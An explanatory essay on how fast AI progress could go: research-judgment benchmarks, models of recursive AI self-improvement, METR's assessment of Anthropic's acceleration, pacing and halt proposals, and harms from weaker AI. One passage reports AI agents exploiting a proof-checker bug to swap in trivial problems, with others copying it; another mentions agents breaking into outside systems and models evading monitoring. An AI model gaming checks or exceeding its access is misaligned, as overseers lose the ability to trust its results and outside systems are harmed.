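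Models do much worse at judging research before anyone has carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had already compared the proposals and discussed their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

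TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. That can't easily explain a score of 60%, though, because such a model should still agree with good researchers about as often as they agree with one another.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in how models come up with ideas. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often found the right topics and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. A model far ahead of its field would also fail to match what the field did next, but expert reviews suggest that most of the models' unusual ideas were weaker, rather than opportunities that people had missed. Reviewers who didn't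 know who had written each proposal rated the AI proposals furthest below the human ones on expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

Feedback probably explains much of the contrast between these tests. In TasteVal a model gets a score after every experiment, so it can recover from a bad guess. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. TASTE gives models no experiments to learn from. METR's results on tasks that call for judgment also support this explanation.

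Progress could also plateau near the human level if the only feedback available is human judgment. Reinforcement learning needs a standard for deciding what to reward. In mathematics, a proof is right or wrong even if no person could have found it, so training can carry a model past the best mathematicians. If the only standard is expert opinion, training can teach a model to agree with experts but gives it no signal for surpassing them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall progress.

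AI agents can exploit flaws even in a formal check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to report the cheating and eventually staged a boycott.

Developers can avoid relying on expert opinion by waiting to see which ideas work. A research proposal or business plan eventually succeeds or fails, but the result may take years and depends partly on luck. AI's judgment in such fields might then improve only as fast as results come in, even while it keeps advancing quickly in mathematics and programming.

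## Can AI that does AI research overcome a slowdown?

AI already speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, and it could make up for much of a slowdown in spending on compute. It is less clear whether it could keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. That depends on a few numbers that AI companies mostly keep secret. Some published estimates imply that it could, while others imply that it couldn't.

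### Two opposing forces

A company can add research effort by putting better AI to work on the next model. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

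A simple model combines the two forces:

growth rate of A = c × R^m / A^b

A is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent m is the return to research effort. If m is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. The exponent b sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace.

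When people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to hold the pace steady. For that, R^m must grow as fast as A^b, so software doubles m/b times for each doubling of research effort. Researchers usually call this ratio r, and they can estimate it from past progress. In Bloom and his colleagues' data, transistor numbers doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so r for Moore's law was about 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but more research still produced large gains.

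Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(m − b)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and more slowly if r is below 1. Moore's law had a high r but did not accelerate in this way, because transistors didn't do the research needed to improve them.

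### Five doublings, two outcomes

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. In the fading case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so r is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many, so r is about 1.7. The table continues their numbers to five doublings.

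| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading | Months, fading | Papers needed, accelerating | Months, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the five doublings take six months in the accelerating case and 26 months in the other. If the acceleration continued by the same rule, software would become infinitely good after eight months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress would come before r fell.

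Software progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

Progress could continue even if the feedback loop fades, because chips would keep improving. More computing power also lets more AI researchers run, and for r below 1 the model settles into steady growth in which software improves r / (1 − r) times as fast as computing power, in logarithmic terms. If companies froze their spending and better chips increased computing power 1.5-fold a year, then with r at 0.7 software would improve about 2.6-fold a year, close to the threefold improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent algorithms. So a loop far too weak to cause runaway growth could keep algorithms improving at almost their present pace, as long as AI could do all of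 the research.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. They also think automation would immediately shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months, because the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

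The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently developers can train a system, but the loop also depends on how efficiently they can run one. A more serious problem is that Epoch counted researchers as the only input, although those researchers were also getting more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, 1.4 is too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed.

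### Scarce experiments and slow cycles

AI researchers use most of their compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If a million AI systems doing research had to share today's chips, they would have many ideas but would wait a long time to test them.

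Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If experimental compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 41%. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than 1, and Eth and Davidson's central estimate is below 2. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time software doubles, both inputs grow and the threshold returns to 1.

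That reply works only if small experiments show what will happen in a large model. Researchers have tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

Ord argues that the time it takes to train each new model could limit how fast progress accelerates. If training always takes three months, even brilliant AI researchers can produce only four generations a year, and progress can accelerate only if each generation is a bigger step than the last. A developer could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs, but then those gains wouldn't make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson accept that retraining would slow progress but don't think it would necessarily prevent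 an intelligence explosion. Developers can also improve a model without pretraining a new one, as OpenAI seems to have done between GPT-4o and o3.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some new methods help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If developers discover such a method and then scale up their training runs, the past record overstates how much the discovery would have helped on a fixed number of chips, and estimates of r based on that record are too high.

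In the extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, new algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. AI researchers could keep inventing methods, but nobody would have enough chips to benefit from them.

Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. At the size of the 2025 model, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is about a quarter smaller, which lowers r by the same proportion, for example from 1.4 to just under 1.1. An r of 1.1 is still enough for acceleration, but a correction of this size would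 make any estimate between 1 and 1.3 too low for it.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to prevent runaway AI self-improvement. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, even as AI does more and more of the work.

One of Lambert's reasons is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He says most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last few per cent without making the model worse at something else. He also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents might eventually assign the tasks, but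 he expects them to run short of useful tasks too, because similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Finally, he says people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow gains could produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then depend on the other process, which people would still be improving at the old pace.

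Lambert's argument is more convincing about a runaway loop than about the next year or two. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, which would fit a temporary spurt as well as the early stages of an explosion. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

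### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although Anthropic did supply free tokens.

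METR found that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

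When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's slow earlier growth may have inflated its ratio.

The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the company's internal models rule this out. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts were careful in 2025, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

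METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If progress instead became 1.4 times as fast as before, AI's contribution was a speedup of about 1.3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence that AI had caused it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR thinks other factors probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

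### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate r. METR was allowed to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, but it said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but because of the redactions, readers have to take that finding on trust.

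Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up research greatly but had not doubled its pace. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early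 warning threshold for automated research.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. The rate at which ideas get harder to find has also increased since the acceleration began, so she estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work about ten times as fast. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen its redacted parts.

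Cotra expects further improvements in AI to speed up researchers more, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Forecasters were much more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave it 8%.

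The tenfold figure is fragile because Cotra's method squares an uncertain estimate. If AI made overall progress 1.3 times as fast, and algorithms account for half of progress, then algorithms must improve 1.6 times as fast, and researchers must work about 2.6 times as fast (1.6 squared). Cotra points out that her figure is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff report. But the staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR gave the polls little weight because the staff had not thought much about their answers.

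Naam (2026) came to a very different conclusion in September, before METR's assessment appeared. He estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects progress to stay extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he says he could be wrong.

His chart credits a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a company's research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to 9% a point, which is probably too high because the engineers probably overestimated. On these numbers, the feedback loop has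 a little under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, much more than Naam's 10% to 20%.

METR's result helps to choose between these figures. The strength of the loop, s, is the number of further units of progress that each unit leads to. Those s units lead to s² more, and so on, and the loop sustains itself if s reaches 1. If s is below 1, and compute and staff keep growing as before, the loop eventually makes progress 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. On Naam's estimate, progress would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run. If AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, s is about 0.4, and if the speedup is 1.3 times, s is a little over 0.2. The full effect takes time to build up, so s could be higher than the present pace suggests.

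So Naam probably underestimates the loop, at least at Anthropic, but METR's findings can be explained without a self-sustaining loop. If the loop's strength stayed at 0.4, Anthropic would progress 1.7 times as fast as before, but no faster. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if the strength keeps rising until it passes 1. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helps researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

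Their 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. They cite another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and their 9% would already be above it. But research effort may also have been growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

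### The measurement that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be how much more research a company gets from a better model when nothing else changes. A company could give similar teams the same experimental compute for a few months, but give some of them a model that scores ten points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It would then measure how much each team had improved its algorithms. Davidson recommends testing them all at one fixed training size, so that methods that help only at scale don't distort the result.

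If the threshold is 15%, a self-sustaining loop would mean that teams with the better model got more than four times as much research done as the other teams. If Naam is right, they would get only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much done. Even a trial with fairly few teams could distinguish these two outcomes. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether the loop was getting stronger, as Cotra expects. To locate the threshold, outsiders would also need to know how fast algorithms improve at a fixed training size and how fast companies' spending on each kind of research input grows. Cunningham and colleagues think companies could publish such figures without revealing much.

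## Could people stop AI progress on purpose?

People could stop AI progress, but as of early December 2026 no law or international agreement limits how capable AI may become. The leading developers have begun to propose limits and to accept short delays. A halt lasting years would need the United States and China to agree on a limit and verify each other's compliance, and they are nowhere near doing so.

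A deliberate halt would also be easier to end than a technical one, because companies could resume work by breaking their promise to stop. If they had instead run out of text to train on, they would first have to invent a way to make progress without more of it.

### What the companies offered in November

Much of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said the world lacked such tools, and each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Pachocki, who signed it, wrote in September that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment (getting an AI to behave as its developers intend) and monitoring to keep scaling at full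 speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its trained parameters from theft, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

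On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each developer judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody else does.

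### Why six weeks buys only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's training delay. In the median estimate, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

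The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still test new methods and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. When pretraining starts in January, it will use whatever they have learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given researchers during those six weeks. If it would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

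Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That may be true of launch dates, but if Anthropic's abilities fall only two or three days behind, the delay is both a small sacrifice and a small benefit. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Michael Parekh (2026) noted in his newsletter. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, as a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out. This may matter more than the delay because it slows the research itself.

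Waiting periods delay progress more because they apply to every new AI model. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait that stays in place while AI increasingly speeds up its own development delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

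Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead. A 14-day wait for every new AI model delayed superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months for every new AI model.

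All these estimates depend on a single model in which AI eventually speeds up research enormously. If the feedback loop is weak, keeping new AI models out of research will gain even less time, though the world will also have more time to begin with.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

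### Stopping development and withholding release

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from people who would misuse the models, but it does not stop development. A model used only inside the company can still speed up research there or cause an accident.

If every developer withheld its new models, AI would seem to outsiders to stall while it kept improving inside the companies. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored almost seven points higher on the company's capability index than its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. That gap is about two months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's internal models since August, and a long pause in releases would widen it.

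A halt to development would look nearly the opposite. Companies could keep releasing models they had already trained, so users might see improvements for months after the work had stopped. They could also keep earning money from existing models, which makes a halt less ruinous than it sounds for companies that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

### Choosing what to limit

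OpenAI suggests pretraining loss as a measure, and Pachocki published its figures in November. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage by showing competitors where it stands, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for doing it. He considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

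Kaplan also welcomed the idea, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also, with almost no sacrifice, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

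The first objection is serious because a company at its loss limit could still make a lot of progress. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss, and it was about twice what Anthropic's internal models gained from August to November. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

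Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a company can measure the first two properly only after it has built the model. It can at least use loss to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure, but a fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute triples each year on the same chips. To hold it level, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, leaving a twenty-seventh of the original after three years. Slightly smaller cuts might be enough, because researchers with less compute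 for experiments would find fewer improvements.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They pointed out that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and that more and more groups are trying to build it.

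Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less computing than the largest clusters of 2024 could do in about 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. Inspectors enforcing a halt would therefore have to know what many medium-sized data centres were doing, as well as the few giant ones. Their job would get harder as falling costs let secret projects fit into smaller sites. A lasting halt would have to restrict research into better algorithms and chips, or keep extending inspections to smaller sites.

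Even a willing company is hard to check. A cap on research computing would depend on knowing how each company divides its compute, and Anthropic dropped a check of this that METR had planned. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. An agreement between the United States and China would require each country to give the other similar access to its companies and data centres, where both governments have secrets to protect.

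### Laws and talks so far

Existing rules deal mostly with disclosure and internal controls. The details below come from Reuters, The Paypers, the law firm Morrison Foerster and Voice of America.

| Measure | Status | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
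| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Trump–Xi talks | November 2026 | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed, without details |

None of the three state laws caps capability, so a developer could comply with all of them while improving its models as fast as it liked. The penalties are also small for companies this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. Still, auditors who understand how AI companies work would be useful if a government ever set a limit on capability.

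The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi produced even fewer enforceable commitments. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents after an earlier summit in September.

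Amodei's proposals for a federal law go much further. He would let the government block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects bitter arguments over how to use it, because the science of assessing such risks is so immature. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

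Congress may become more receptive to regulating AI in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill, but that federal legislation has largely stalled and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Pressure for and against a halt

Voters are one source of pressure for a halt. Stanton quotes the view that they used the midterm elections to show they were "unhappy about AI". They also rejected nearly all the data centres on the ballot. But opposition to a nearby data centre doesn't easily turn into support for a treaty, and developers can build elsewhere.

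Accidents could change opinion much faster. After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, companies published investigations, but there was no general halt. An accident that did serious damage in both the United States and China would give the two governments a shared reason to stop. A smaller accident would probably lead to a repair and a promise to be more careful.

Commercial rivalry works against a halt, because a company that stops alone gives up its lead, whereas a financial bust would slow its competitors too. Amodei hopes that a leading company can set an example that others have to follow, and says that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when they lose recruits for lacking them. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Stopping would also harm people whose diseases AI might have cured. Amodei, whose father died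 of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

National rivalry is the hardest obstacle to remove. If American companies stopped while Chinese developers kept going, a lead of six to twelve months would be gone within a year. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow down moderately and use export controls on chips to hold China back. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

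The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would start again, but go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. In that case, the pause would last a few months and use up part of the American lead.

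## How can AI weaker than superintelligence do serious harm?

Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could do a lot of damage with existing models. A criminal can use thousands of cheap copies of a fairly clever AI to defraud a great many people. Institutions can do harm by relying on AI for decisions it makes badly. If AI reached human level before it stalled, very large numbers of AI systems acting together could also be dangerous.

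### What each harm requires

In his March 2025 essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was moving from Google to Anthropic, ranked the harms he feared by how good AI would have to be to cause them.

| Harm | How good AI would have to be |
|---|---|
| Phishing on a huge scale | About as good as it already was |
| Mass surveillance | A little better |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better |
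| Bioweapons made by individuals, or human extinction | Better than people at basically every task |

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. Generic messages go to millions of people and fool few of them. A message written for one victim, perhaps in the name of their boss, works much better, but Carlini points out that a person needs hours or days to research each target. Suppose that work costs a criminal $200 and one attempt in 50 succeeds. The scam is then profitable only if the average theft is more than $10,000. If an AI no cleverer than the criminal does the same work for 50 cents, the average theft only has to exceed $25, so almost anyone becomes a profitable target.

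The bottom row of the table already looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't prove the models would have helped, but the possibility arose long before any AI was better than people at basically every task. Because AI abilities are so uneven, AI that stalls at a modest general level could still have some dangerous skills.

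Some harm comes from AI that isn't good enough for its job. Carlini notes that landlords and employers already use models to screen applicants, and that the people they wrongly reject can't find out why. He worries more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people than about one enormous failure. That is only a few dollars each, so hardly anyone would sue. Better AI would make fewer of these mistakes, so a stall could prolong this kind of harm.

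### Hacking

Carlini gave two examples of abilities that would let AI cause "mass havoc". One was finding unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most internet servers. The other was quickly factoring the large numbers that protect much encrypted data. AI can now find such flaws in Linux. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand Linux flaws, each of which could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

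*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that AI-assisted searching drives most of what the company is seeing. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's bug-hunting programme, Glasswing, with only 442 of the flaws. Many other researchers and companies must therefore already be able to find flaws with AI.

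The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit rises with the total. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google also found the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

A doubling is serious, but it isn't mass havoc. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A criminal who finds a flaw still has to break in unnoticed and get the money out.

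The number of reported software flaws is also a poor measure of danger. Wilson (2026) points out in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Attackers who find a flaw themselves have no reason to report it, so the count misses some of the most dangerous ones. Each flaw also counts once, whether criminals use it against one company or 10,000.

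### Why danger can grow after progress stops

An ability becomes more dangerous as more people can afford it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and better algorithms together cut the cost of running AI by a factor of four each year.

The two trends might not both continue during a stall. If AI stopped improving because researchers had run out of ideas, algorithms might stop getting more efficient too. Costs would then fall only as fast as chips improved, by a factor of 1.5 a year. The table shows the cost of an AI project that takes $1 billion of computing today.

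| Years from now | Costs fall fourfold a year | Only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $444 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million | $198 million |
| 6 | $244,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $39 million |
| 10 | $950 | $17 million |

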